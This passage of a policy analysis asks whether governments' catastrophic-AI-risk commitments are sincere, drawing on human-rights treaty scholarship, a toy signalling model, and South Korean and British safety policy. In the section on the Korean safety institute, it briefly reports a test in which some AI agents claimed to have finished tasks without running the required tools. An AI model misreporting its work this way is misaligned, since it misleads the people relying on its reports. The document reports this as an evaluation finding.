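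Pressure to restore the stronger language has grown since then. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reported in September that 22 heads of state and government had called for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems. In October, according to *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026), members of the Swiss parliament from every party group demanded that the government put global AI risks at the centre of the summit.

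In November the government opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Less than two weeks later Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the government was supporting what appears to be a different motion, from all the party groups, for a more ambitious summit. Andrey, who backs that motion, says the government hesitated at first and has since become keener. He wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear power and large banks. He also wants independent testing, because developers now largely check their own models.

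The official plan leaves room for such a change. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by BAKOM, the federal communications office, describes the two priorities as open enough to accommodate new developments, and the organisers will hold "Road to Geneva" consultations before the summit. If the final text does warn of severe harm again, pressure from Swiss politicians will be one likely reason. Imitation of Britain will be a poor explanation, since Britain itself has endorsed a declaration without such a warning.

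## How could an observer tell belief from the pursuit of standing, and does the difference matter?

Nearly all the governments that described severe AI risks in Seoul later endorsed a declaration that mentioned none, so their signatures do not show which believed the warning. Scholars of human rights have a similar problem, because governments that torture prisoners often ratify treaties against torture. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) sorts governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value a treaty's content and expect to comply with it. Strategic ratifiers want diplomatic rewards, the approval of some group at home or abroad, or relief from criticism. "False negatives" agree with a treaty but do not ratify it. The United States is Simmons's standard example, because it had not ratified the conventions on the rights of women and children, although its laws protected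 both groups reasonably well.

The same distinction applies to promises about AI. A government adopts a commitment sincerely when it does so because it accepts the content and intends to act on it, and strategically when it does so for the credit, access or relief from pressure that the commitment brings.

Strategic ratification is a gamble. The government gets its reward at once, while the burdens of complying come later, if at all. Simmons argues that the gamble makes sense only if others are unlikely to discover that the commitment is empty, so empty commitments should be most common where information is poor. Information about AI commitments is usually poor. Observers can document torture, at least roughly, but a government with no frontier developer to supervise can promise to take loss of control seriously and then go for years without doing anything that would confirm or refute the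 promise.

### Why declarations reveal less than treaties

Simmons's categories fit AI declarations only loosely, because declarations are not binding. Ratifying a treaty usually requires a vote in the legislature, and courts may later apply the treaty against the government. A prime minister can endorse a summit declaration without asking parliament, and no judge will enforce it. Because agreeing to a declaration is easier and carries less legal risk, we should expect more strategic adoption than with treaties.

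False negatives should be rarer for the same reason. Simmons explains them mainly by obstacles at home, such as opponents in the legislature, provinces that guard their powers, and judges whose use of a treaty is hard to predict. Federalism does not stop a government from endorsing a declaration, but it may help explain why the United States and Switzerland, both rich and highly federal, were among only five countries that had not ratified the convention on children's rights in the mid-1990s.

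However, a country's signature can be missing from an AI declaration for reasons that Simmons did not need to consider. The host may not have invited the country, or the country may have refused to sign because it found the text too weak. Britain gave roughly the second reason in Paris. If it was telling the truth, it refused because it was more worried about AI and national security than the drafters were.

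### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers can show when an act reveals belief. Suppose an act brings a government *s* units of standing and has drawbacks worth *c* units. A government that believes in catastrophic risk also expects *b* units of safety from the act. Believers act when *s* + *b* is at least *c*, and other governments act when *s* is at least *c*. Let *b* be 3, and let *s* start at 4 and later fall to 1.

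| Act | Cost (*c*) | Who acts when *s* = 4 | Who acts when *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a declaration | 1 | Everyone | Everyone |
| Funding an AI safety institute | 3 | Everyone | Believers only |
| Accepting a binding duty | 6 | Believers only | Nobody |
| Taking a still costlier step | 9 | Nobody | Nobody |

When standing is worth 4, an observer learns nothing from the declaration or the institute, because every government finds them worthwhile. Accepting the binding duty does show belief. At a cost of 9 even believers abstain, so inaction does not show disbelief. In general, an act separates believers from nonbelievers only if it costs more than *s* and no more than *s* + *b*. Such an act is a costly signal, because a state without the belief would not find it worthwhile. Game theorists call this outcome a separating equilibrium, and Simmons applies the term to treaties that are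 hard to ratify.

If the audience loses interest and *s* falls to 1, the informative range moves down. Keeping the institute revealed nothing while it was popular, but now only believers would keep it. Even believers would now refuse the binding duty. A government that passed no AI law after Washington lost interest may therefore have been as worried as before.

Motives are probably mixed in most real cases, and the model allows for that. A believer that accepts the binding duty gains 4 in standing and 3 in safety, which together exceed the cost of 6, though neither does alone. The government needed both motives, so it makes little sense to call one of them the real one. It is more useful to ask what the government would have done without an audience. With *s* at zero, it would have funded the institute but not accepted the duty.

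Accepting a binding duty is evidence of sincerity only if governments expect to have to obey it. In *The Cost of Commitment*, Hathaway argues that the expected burden of joining a treaty depends both on how burdensome compliance is and on how likely a government is to have to comply. Suppose the duty in the table has a one-in-three chance of being enforced. An insincere government that will comply only if forced expects a burden of 2, which is less than the 4 it gains in standing, so it accepts. A sincere government intends to bear the full burden of 6 and accepts too. Acceptance no longer distinguishes the two governments, although the duty is legally binding.

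Hathaway's figures on human rights fit this reasoning. Of the countries with the most recorded acts of genocide, 47 per cent had ratified the Genocide Convention at the time, compared with 50 per cent of those with none. For the convention against torture, the rate was about 40 per cent among both the countries with the worst torture records and those with the best.

A government may also gain something the model leaves out. If a safety rule protected domestic companies from foreign rivals, and that was worth 2, a government that didn't believe in the risk would also accept the duty. A burdensome act is therefore evidence that standing isn't the whole explanation, but it is evidence of belief only once we have ruled out commercial advantage and pressure from allies.

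In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) doubts that signalling explains much about human rights treaties. Governments send costly signals to win the trust of partners when both sides could gain from cooperating, but a country can stop torturing people without a partner. Signalling theory should suit AI better, because a country's safety from AI depends on what other governments and their companies do. But Simmons also points out that signalling models predict who will comply without explaining why some governments were more committed to begin with, and that gap remains for AI.

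### Four tests

Under the model, an observer would look first at what a government gives up. Nobody can measure what standing is worth to a government, so the most useful evidence is a sacrifice that standing is unlikely to repay, such as adopting a rule that angers an industry the government usually protects, or a position that annoys the states it hopes to impress. Spending money is a weaker test for rich countries. The timing of the sacrifice also matters. Simmons distinguishes sacrifices made before a commitment, which screen out insincere governments, from losses that follow a breach, which can keep even an insincere government to its word. Summit declarations involve very little of either.

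Whether a government continues its safety work after its audience has changed is probably a better test, because the change removes one possible motive. But public bodies also survive through habit or because closing them can be embarrassing, and a government might be waiting for the old audience to return. A larger budget or stronger legal powers would be more convincing evidence of belief than survival.

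Specific language should also be informative, since a government that expects to break a promise has good reason to keep it vague. A failure to run a particular test by a particular date is easier to prove than a failure to "address risks". But governments may borrow specific words from others, as most signatories of the ministers' statement in Seoul probably did. Detail is better evidence in documents that a government writes for its own use, such as an emergency plan or instructions to a regulator.

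Finally, an observer can compare what a government tells foreigners with what it tells its own country. Ministers who believe in a danger will normally mention it to the finance ministry, the parliament and the companies that would have to change their behaviour. If they mention it only at summits, they are more likely to be seeking standing. South Korea's delegation at Bletchley gave some reason for this suspicion when it endorsed a warning of catastrophe and told other delegations that Seoul favoured minimal regulation. The two positions are compatible, because a government can want strict rules for a few dangerous models and light rules for everything else. A government that was more worried in private than in public would be easier to judge, because its private warnings could not improve its standing with outsiders.

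A government could pass any one of these tests for reasons unrelated to belief. Without belief, it would be much harder to explain expensive work that continued for years, served a precise purpose and attracted no foreign attention.

### Believers who do little

The tests have a serious bias, because a government can believe in the risk and still be able to do almost nothing useful about it. In the model, *b* is the safety that a government expects from its *own* act, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the act would reduce the chance of one. If a government thinks that a catastrophe would do 300 units of harm to its country and that a binding duty would lower the probability by one percentage point, *b* is 3, as before. If the duty would lower the probability by only a tenth of a point, *b* is 0.3, and the government will give up no more than 4.3 units in total.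 It then refuses the binding duty, as an unbeliever would, even if its ministers are frightened of a catastrophe.

A country without a frontier developer is usually closer to the second case, so its inaction is weaker evidence of disbelief than inaction by the United States would be. The cost test therefore tends to make middle powers look less sincere than they are.

Two kinds of behaviour avoid much of this problem. One is preparation that protects a country whatever others do, such as plans for a large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, because a believer gets the full benefit of it. The other is a conditional offer. If twenty countries acting together could lower the probability by a full point, *b* would return to 3 for each of them, and believers should accept a burdensome duty on condition that the rest do too. Such offers are weaker evidence of belief if everyone knows the condition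 will never be met, since they then commit a country to nothing.

### Whose belief counts?

The people in a government may disagree. The head of government may want a successful summit while a security ministry worries about biological weapons, a science ministry worries about losing investment, and researchers in the safety institute worry about loss of control. When their concerns differ like this, the question of whether the country "believes" in catastrophic risk has no clear answer.

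It is more practical to ask whose change of mind would have changed the decision. For a declaration, this is usually the leader or a few advisers. A safety institute also depends on the officials who renew its budget, and a binding law needs a majority in the legislature. The scientists' beliefs affect the quality of an institute's work but may have little to do with whether the government funds it, so their worry is poor evidence that the cabinet is worried. Conversely, a worried prime minister who cannot get a bill through parliament will look indifferent to anyone who checks only which laws passed, much like Simmons's false negatives.

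Simmons notes that preferences on rights shift with governing coalitions and that an election can replace a government that fully meant to comply. When a country drops a commitment after an election, the earlier government may still have been sincere. A commitment's persistence is therefore best measured within one government's term, or across a change of party if the question is whether the belief has spread beyond the people who first held it.

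### When insincere words become binding

The difference between sincere and strategic adoption would matter less if governments had to keep promises they never meant. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) describes how this can happen through rhetorical entrapment. A government declares support for a principle, for whatever reason, and others quote the principle back when it wants to act differently. The government goes along because openly rejecting the principle would damage its credibility.

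Schimmelfennig studies the European Union's decision to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1958 allowed "any European state" to apply. During the Cold War, leaders could praise European unity without having to admit the communist countries, which were not going to apply. After 1989 the new democracies asked to join, but most member governments were reluctant. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. Of the twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment.

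The applicants had little bargaining power. Most of them did between 40 and 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while trade with them made up no more than about 5 per cent of the EU members' external trade on average. The applicants and their supporters inside the EU relied instead on the members' own words. Hungary's foreign minister argued that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons and should do the same again. The European Commission's president, Jacques Delors, mocked leaders who made tearful speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

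France's reaction shows how the pressure worked. According to an adviser's memoirs, President François Mitterrand felt morally awkward about resisting. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of membership, but kept obstructing a commitment by the whole Community. Hungary's prime minister then announced, "I have confidence in the French President's word." Each small concession made the next harder to refuse, and in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten countries.

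Schimmelfennig does not think that the reluctant governments changed their minds. They stopped opposing enlargement in public and fought over minor trade concessions instead. Voters did not force them to do this, since public support for enlargement was low and falling. The argument does not depend on whether anyone was sincere, which is useful because researchers cannot observe what ministers believe. But its main evidence is that governments stayed silent, and they could have done so because they didn't care or because they expected the consequences to come after they had left office. Schimmelfennig accepts that agreement was easier because enlargement was still far off, and has no direct evidence that fear of losing credibility was decisive.

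Entrapment also requires that the target has already declared its support, that the principle is clear enough to make evasion obvious, and that the target cares what the group thinks of it. In a debate summarised in Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, Thomas Risse stresses that opponents must share the community's identity. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* still finds strong support for the theory, but warns that populist competitors and the wider crisis of the liberal order call for a more careful account of its limits.

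AI summits meet these conditions poorly. They have no fixed membership, no shared political identity and no equivalent of the European Commission to remind governments of what they said last time. Their standards are mostly vague, although the Seoul ministers' plan to work on risk thresholds was specific enough for critics to quote. The later summit texts suggest, but do not prove, that the Seoul wording bound few governments.

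Entrapment may be more likely at home than at the UN, because a minister can leave a UN meeting but has to answer the same parliament's questions for years. Members of the Swiss parliament are already asking questions before the Geneva summit.

### When words change nothing

Decoupling is the opposite outcome, in which a government adopts a policy and carries on as before. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, the sociologists Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) argue that modern states derive many of their features from worldwide models of what a state should have and do. These models set out goals such as equality and economic progress, and governments everywhere build policies around them. They treat decoupling as one result, because a country can adopt the standard policy without the means or the local demand to carry it out.

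A safety institute can do little to reduce risk even when the government and researchers behind it are sincere. A science ministry might set up an institute modelled on Britain's, give it a dozen staff, and then find that it cannot persuade a foreign company to hand over an unreleased model. An observer who saw only the lack of results could easily mistake a shortage of capacity for insincerity.

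Decoupling policy from practice may be getting harder for organisations to sustain. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes growing pressure on them to align the two, as people put more emphasis on accountability and transparency. That pressure depends on someone being able to see what organisations do, which is often difficult with AI.

### What human rights treaties did to conduct

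Nobody has run a large statistical comparison of AI commitments and later conduct, and there are too few commitments for a good one. The closest evidence comes from human rights treaties, and it is divided. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years to study genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. Countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better records than those that had not. Hathaway then asked whether the ratifying countries' records were better than one would expect given their wealth, wars, level of democracy and other characteristics.

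Hathaway found that ratifying the main global human rights treaties usually made no statistically significant difference to countries' records, and where there was a difference, the ratifying countries did worse. But the two negative results depended on which controls she used. Ratifying the Genocide Convention went with worse records only when she controlled for fixed differences between countries, and ratifying the torture convention did so only when she left those controls out. Full democracies were a partial exception, since those that ratified had better records than expected on genocide and women's representation, and on civil liberties if they had accepted a protocol that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. But they did worse than expected on torture.

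Hathaway's explanation is that a treaty both creates law and lets a government express a position. When other countries reward the position and nobody monitors the conduct, ratifying can relieve pressure for real change. If the same happened in AI, a government that hosted a safety summit could then face fewer demands for a safety law. But Hathaway acknowledges that governments with worse records may have been more inclined to ratify, and could not find a statistical method to rule this out. The figures therefore do not establish that ratification made anything worse.

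Later work confirmed that many commitments were empty from the start. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, found that 81 per cent of the states that ratified the torture convention, and 78 per cent of the democracies among them, violated it in the same year. One reported incident counted as a violation, so the figure mixes isolated abuses with deliberate policy. With a threshold of 50 incidents, an average of 42 per cent of ratifiers were violators in a given year. Powell and Staton explain this with a model in which states that refuse to ratify are treated as pariahs. States with weak courts risk little by ratifying, because victims rarely sue if they expect to get nothing.

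Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found that governments often ratified human rights treaties as "window dressing" and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. But their data, from 1976 to 1999, also supported the claim that the growing legitimacy of human rights improved governments' practices through the work of civil society. An empty promise by one government may therefore strengthen a norm that campaigners use against others.

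Simmons is more optimistic, drawing on statistics and case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. On average, ratification led to better practices, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Simmons accepts that foreign governments rarely enforce these treaties. The treaties work from inside the country, where ratification can put a subject on the national agenda, give people an argument in court, and encourage them to organise. Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the torture convention without expecting later Chilean governments to use it to hold him accountable.

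In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) explains why the effect of human rights treaties depends on the type of regime. People organise when they have both something to gain and some chance of success. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of these rights, and citizens of stable autocracies have little hope of winning them. Between 2005 and 2011 Simmons also surveyed well-informed people in the United States and Colombia about limits on the psychological abuse of detainees. A random half learned from the question that their country had ratified a treaty outlawing such abuse. The results suggested that people who know about a legal commitment hold their government to it, though a survey answer is weak evidence that someone would vote or sue over the issue.

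Hathaway and Simmons disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both found that a treaty's effect depends on domestic politics, and *Justice Lost* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) notes that the hopeful findings came from democratic or democratising states. Neither Hathaway nor Simmons could assign treaties to countries at random, so both had to separate the effect of ratifying from the effect of being the kind of country that ratifies. Simmons explains more persuasively *how* an insincere promise could change conduct, because she identifies people with a reason to enforce it.

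AI commitments may lack people with a strong reason to demand compliance. A prisoner who has been tortured knows it and can sue, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims. Scientists, campaigners and members of parliament would have to act on everyone's behalf, and most citizens have more pressing concerns. But rights treaties had little effect in stable democracies partly because citizens there already had the rights, whereas few citizens anywhere have comparable legal protection against dangerous AI. By Simmons's logic, AI commitments should therefore have the most effect in democracies, where people can organise and still have something to gain. Most summit hosts are such democracies, although a non-binding declaration gives their citizens much weaker grounds for demanding compliance than a treaty would.

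### When the motive matters

Motive matters most when foreign governments cannot see what a government does. A strategic government has no reason to spend money on secret intelligence work or on emergency plans that no foreign official will read, while a sincere one does. Motive also matters when standing and safety conflict, for example if a powerful ally asks a government to drop a test that its own experts consider necessary. In the toy model, such a request lowers *s*, possibly below zero, and only belief can then justify keeping the test.

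Motive matters much less where outsiders can observe conduct and penalise a breach. Simmons describes the political scientist Xinyuan Dai's argument that even weak international bodies can help domestic groups by publishing information about what their government has done. For AI, that could mean a public record of which tests each government promised, who was responsible for them, and whether they took place.

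The distinction also affects how to deal with a government. If it sincerely fears catastrophe but does little, it probably needs technical help or partners who will act with it, and more praise will not change much. If it wants standing, other states can make their praise depend on something they can check. A government that cares only about its reputation may then do useful work for as long as its reputation depends on it.

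## What have these states done about catastrophic risk that costs them something?

South Korea, Britain, Singapore and Japan have each done some work on the dangers that ministers described in Seoul, but none of them has given up much. South Korea has a binding law for the largest AI models, but in mid-2026 its threshold was too high to cover any Korean company's model, and the government has postponed most fines. Britain tests advanced models on a far larger scale, but developers take part voluntarily. Japan and Singapore rely mainly on guidance. Still, some of this work has continued long after the Seoul summit and through changes of government, which is hard to explain as an attempt to win praise.

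### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI bill was stuck in the National Assembly when the Seoul summit opened in May 2024. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills. The Assembly had voted to impeach President Yoon twelve days earlier, so his influence is unlikely to explain why the bill passed. The Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026.

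Most of the Act promotes AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 17 articles on developing the technology and the industry, and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. The Assembly inserted three of the development articles later, as numbers such as 17-2 show, but has added none to the part on trustworthiness.

South Korea's Act regulates only three things, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*: "high-impact" AI in fields such as medicine and energy, transparency about AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" AI. The safety rules matter most for catastrophic risk.

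Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems meet all three of its conditions, according to 윤's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026). The system's training must have taken at least 10^26 computing operations, and the system must use the most advanced technology and threaten grave harm to basic rights. The company responsible has to identify, assess and reduce the risks, and keep monitoring the system. The law firm Cooley says in its summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), that companies may also need a risk management plan and measures to protect users.

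Schwab and colleagues use the same 10^26 threshold to identify frontier developers, and they found no Korean company that had reached it by 30 July 2026. On their figures, Article 32 did not apply to any Korean company during its first six months. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so the developer of a model between the two thresholds normally has special duties in Europe but none under Article 32.

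A duty that applies only to foreign companies is weak evidence that South Korea believes in catastrophic risk. It might help Korean developers slightly, because only their rivals would have to comply. The duty is more likely to hurt South Korea diplomatically, since many of the largest models are American and Washington might object. It would also burden South Korea more if the country's own attempt to build frontier models succeeded.

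The Act sets a precise computation threshold but describes the danger vaguely. Schwab and colleagues found that it does not mention help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It covers harms to areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and basic rights. South Korea's science minister had co-chaired the Seoul meeting that described both dangers in detail, so the government accepted much stronger language there than the Assembly later wrote into law.

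### Enforcement

The science ministry has postponed most enforcement of the Act. The US International Trade Administration reports that during a grace period of at least a year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Asia News Network reports that officials may extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

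*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is harsher. It says the grace period will last several years and quotes ministry documents that promise an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Other accounts say only "at least one year", so IAPP may be exaggerating the length, but the quoted phrase suggests that the ministry intended to suspend regulation in practice. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a draft decree of September 2025 had already raised the idea of a grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies.

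In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). A government that cared only about pleasing industry could have agreed, but unenforced obligations burden industry very little, so this was a small act of resistance.

Members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, some of which would strengthen it (안 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another, from the governing Democratic Party, would make companies limit in advance what AI agents are allowed to do. Others would loosen the rules, such as by exempting simple photo edits from labelling. The two safety bills suggest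 that concern about advanced AI has spread beyond Yoon's circle, although legislators give up little by proposing a bill.

In November 2026 South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, ZDNet Korea, 2026) reports one exception, a separate law for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover. That law could eventually contain the country's most serious measures against catastrophic misuse.

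### The Korean safety institute

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, six months after Yoon announced it at the summit. It is part of ETRI, a state electronics and telecommunications research institute. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that it started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that the institute was not a regulatory agency and would not hinder Korean companies abroad. At the opening he promised to help them reduce risks that could hurt their competitiveness, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

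The institute therefore serves industry as well as safety, but much of its testing is relevant to catastrophic risk. Its evaluators test whether advanced models help with cyberattacks, provide dangerous biological information, or let users bypass safeguards. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page also lists responding to AI risks in national security among the institute's tasks. The government has been fairly consistent here, because it funds domestic work on some of the dangers it acknowledged abroad.

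It pays very little for it, however. ZDNet Korea's 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, compared South Korea's institute with its counterparts, mostly using figures from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the Assembly:

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not reported | 8.9 billion won (about $6 million) |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion won ($16 million) |
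| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long term | More than 80 billion won ($54 million) |
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Not reported | About 121.6 billion won ($82 million) |

The staff numbers are not fully comparable, because the South Korean figure covers only the evaluation office and the British figure covers the whole institute. Lee Jeong-heon also had a reason to choose an unflattering comparison, since he wants the law to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. But six technical evaluators is still very few compared with Britain's hundred or more technical staff. The British institute's budget is about fourteen times as large, although Britain's economy is only about twice the size of South Korea's.

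The South Korean institute has five servers with the specialised chips needed to run advanced models, and it rents two of them. Lee's office considers this too little to test the largest models properly. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but at first it published only their names and the kinds of test. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, ZDNet Korea, 2026) describes the institute's first report with detailed results, published in June 2026. The report was a joint study with Singapore that tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary tasks. Some agents did their tasks well but handled the data badly, and some claimed to have finished without running the tools they needed. The report does not name the models.

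The institute may have kept its results private to protect South Korea's standing, so the secrecy is weaker evidence of sincerity than unpublished work usually is. According to 이, people in the industry think the institute was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models lag behind foreign ones. Kim now intends to publish nearly everything unless the company concerned refuses, which still lets a developer keep a bad result secret.

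The institute also brings access to companies. The science ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic in June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) quotes the ministry's claim that South Korea was only the fourth country to reach such an agreement with OpenAI. The claim shows that the ministry is interested in rank, though the agreements also provide useful technical knowledge.

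In September 2026 Kim discussed a more ambitious role with ZDNet Korea. The United States and China may find it hard to inspect each other's systems, so a third country might do it for them. The headline of *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) presents this as South Korea's goal. It is a good example of niche diplomacy and would make the world safer if it worked, but South Korea has six technical evaluators and is a long way from being able to do it.

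### Sovereign models and the top-three goal

South Korea allocated 9.9 trillion won, or 6.7 billion dollars, to AI projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development*. The safety institute's budget equals about 0.09 per cent of that sum. Data centres cost more than evaluators in any country, so a large gap is expected, but matching Japan's spending on its institute would take less than one per cent of South Korea's AI budget. South Korea can afford a larger institute, but the government gives it a low priority.

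Much of the AI money supports "sovereign" models, which Korean companies build so the country doesn't have to depend on foreign ones. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential AI council day to day, warned in August 2026 that export controls on the best models could return at any time. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that he cited an American control imposed in June on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) describes a similar fear behind a national cybersecurity model that would help defend critical infrastructure.

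South Korea's cybersecurity project is better evidence than Article 32 that the country believes AI is dangerous. The project costs money, and it would protect South Korea whatever other countries did. But South Korea seems to fear losing access to American models as much as it fears what the models can do, and Korean companies would gain from the project even if no catastrophe were possible.

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies warned publicly that AI might outrun human control, and some of them wanted to slow its development. The council held a seminar on the question on 1 October. *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (박, 2026) reports that Ha accepted that the risks had grown but thought finding a way for South Korea to become a leading AI power was more important. The council proposed developing frontier models and strengthening testing and control even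 faster.

*하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위* (서, 2026) reported that Ha called safe frontier AI essential to making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. At the same event, Kim Sung-hoon, head of the Korean developer Upstage, argued that South Korea should acquire AI that can improve itself before it considers slowing down, which suggests that self-improving AI is not what he fears most.

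The council could take the danger seriously and still refuse to slow down. South Korea is behind the frontier, so a Korean pause would lower the global risk very little and would cost Korean companies a lot. But a worried government would also have good reason to spend heavily on tests and emergency preparation, and the institute's budget shows little sign of that.

### From Yoon to Lee

Lee Jae-myung became president of South Korea in June 2025, after Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety and Britain had removed "safety" from its institute's name. His government could easily have dropped South Korea's safety policy then, but it kept the country's own institute and brought the Act into force. This suggests that the policy did not exist mainly to impress Washington and London.

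Lee's government also kept Yoon's light approach to regulation. In September 2025 the science ministry presented a draft decree based on "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The National AI Committee became the National AI Strategy Committee, which IAPP interprets as a move from oversight towards economic growth. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026) describes changes from Yoon's policy in AI, basic research and the training of specialists. But Lee's government still wants South Korea to be among the top three AI powers, as Yoon's officials did before the Seoul summit.

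That the safety work has continued is therefore only weak evidence of commitment. The Act has an article on the safety institute, so closing the institute would have been awkward, and keeping it costs almost nothing. The evidence would be stronger if Lee's government had greatly enlarged the institute in 2025, when few foreign governments were paying attention. Growth from 2026 onwards would be harder to interpret, because the companies' warnings have made the subject prominent again.

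The evidence is strongest that South Korea wanted to be seen as an advanced AI country and to promote its industry. It was probably also emulating Britain, since Kim told ZDNet Korea that Britain leads in evaluation and that South Korea is working to catch up. The government may also believe that some of the dangers are real, especially cyberattacks, which would explain why the institute tests for them. Given the priorities in the budget, fear of catastrophe is unlikely to be the main driver of South Korean AI policy. The government's concern for safety was probably more than a performance for the summit, because the work continued under a president who had no part in it.

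### How twenty jurisdictions compare

South Korea has done more than almost any comparable state, judging only by its laws. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for four kinds of rules on general-purpose AI: duties to assess large-scale risks, requirements to test models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and the means to detect breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. When a full search found no rule of a given kind, they recorded the absence as a finding.

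They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Britain had 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own. Only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide rules in force that put binding duties on the companies providing the models.

Provisions on testing and verification were common, but only six of the 136 were binding. The study's summary concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires model developers to carry out evaluations. This is probably right, although the body of the study counts Article 30 of South Korea's Act as a binding provision that applies to developers. The official English title of that article is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which sounds like an offer of help rather than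 a duty. Article 32 requires risk assessment, but that differs from a duty to run specified tests on the model.

The study is limited as evidence of what governments believe. It covers what documents require, and usually cannot show whether anyone complies. It leaves out defence and national security, where a government worried about biological weapons might do its most serious work, often in secret. None of the researchers read Korean well, so they relied on AI translation, which they checked by translating the text back, and on a review by an outside expert. The number of provisions is a poor measure of strength, since a long guidance document can contain many weak ones.

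Countries that host summits don't seem to have stronger AI laws. France had no binding provisions apart from EU law, India had one and Switzerland had none, while Brazil, which has not hosted a summit in the series, had 18. The most demanding bills, from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, would put compulsory duties on AI providers. Schwab and colleagues point out that countries with larger AI industries more often chose voluntary rules. We would expect this if governments avoid burdening their own companies, although none of the four bills had passed.

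### The United Kingdom

Britain has spent more on safety testing than the other three countries. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the country's testing institute in 2023, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept it. The institute still tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, and autonomous behaviour, so its change of name is poor evidence that Britain has lost interest.

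The British institute's tests are also unusually specific. A "human uplift" test measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon, and is one of the most direct ways to find out whether a model increases the risk of mass-casualty misuse. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only two documents in their sample, the EU's code of practice and the institute's account of its methods.

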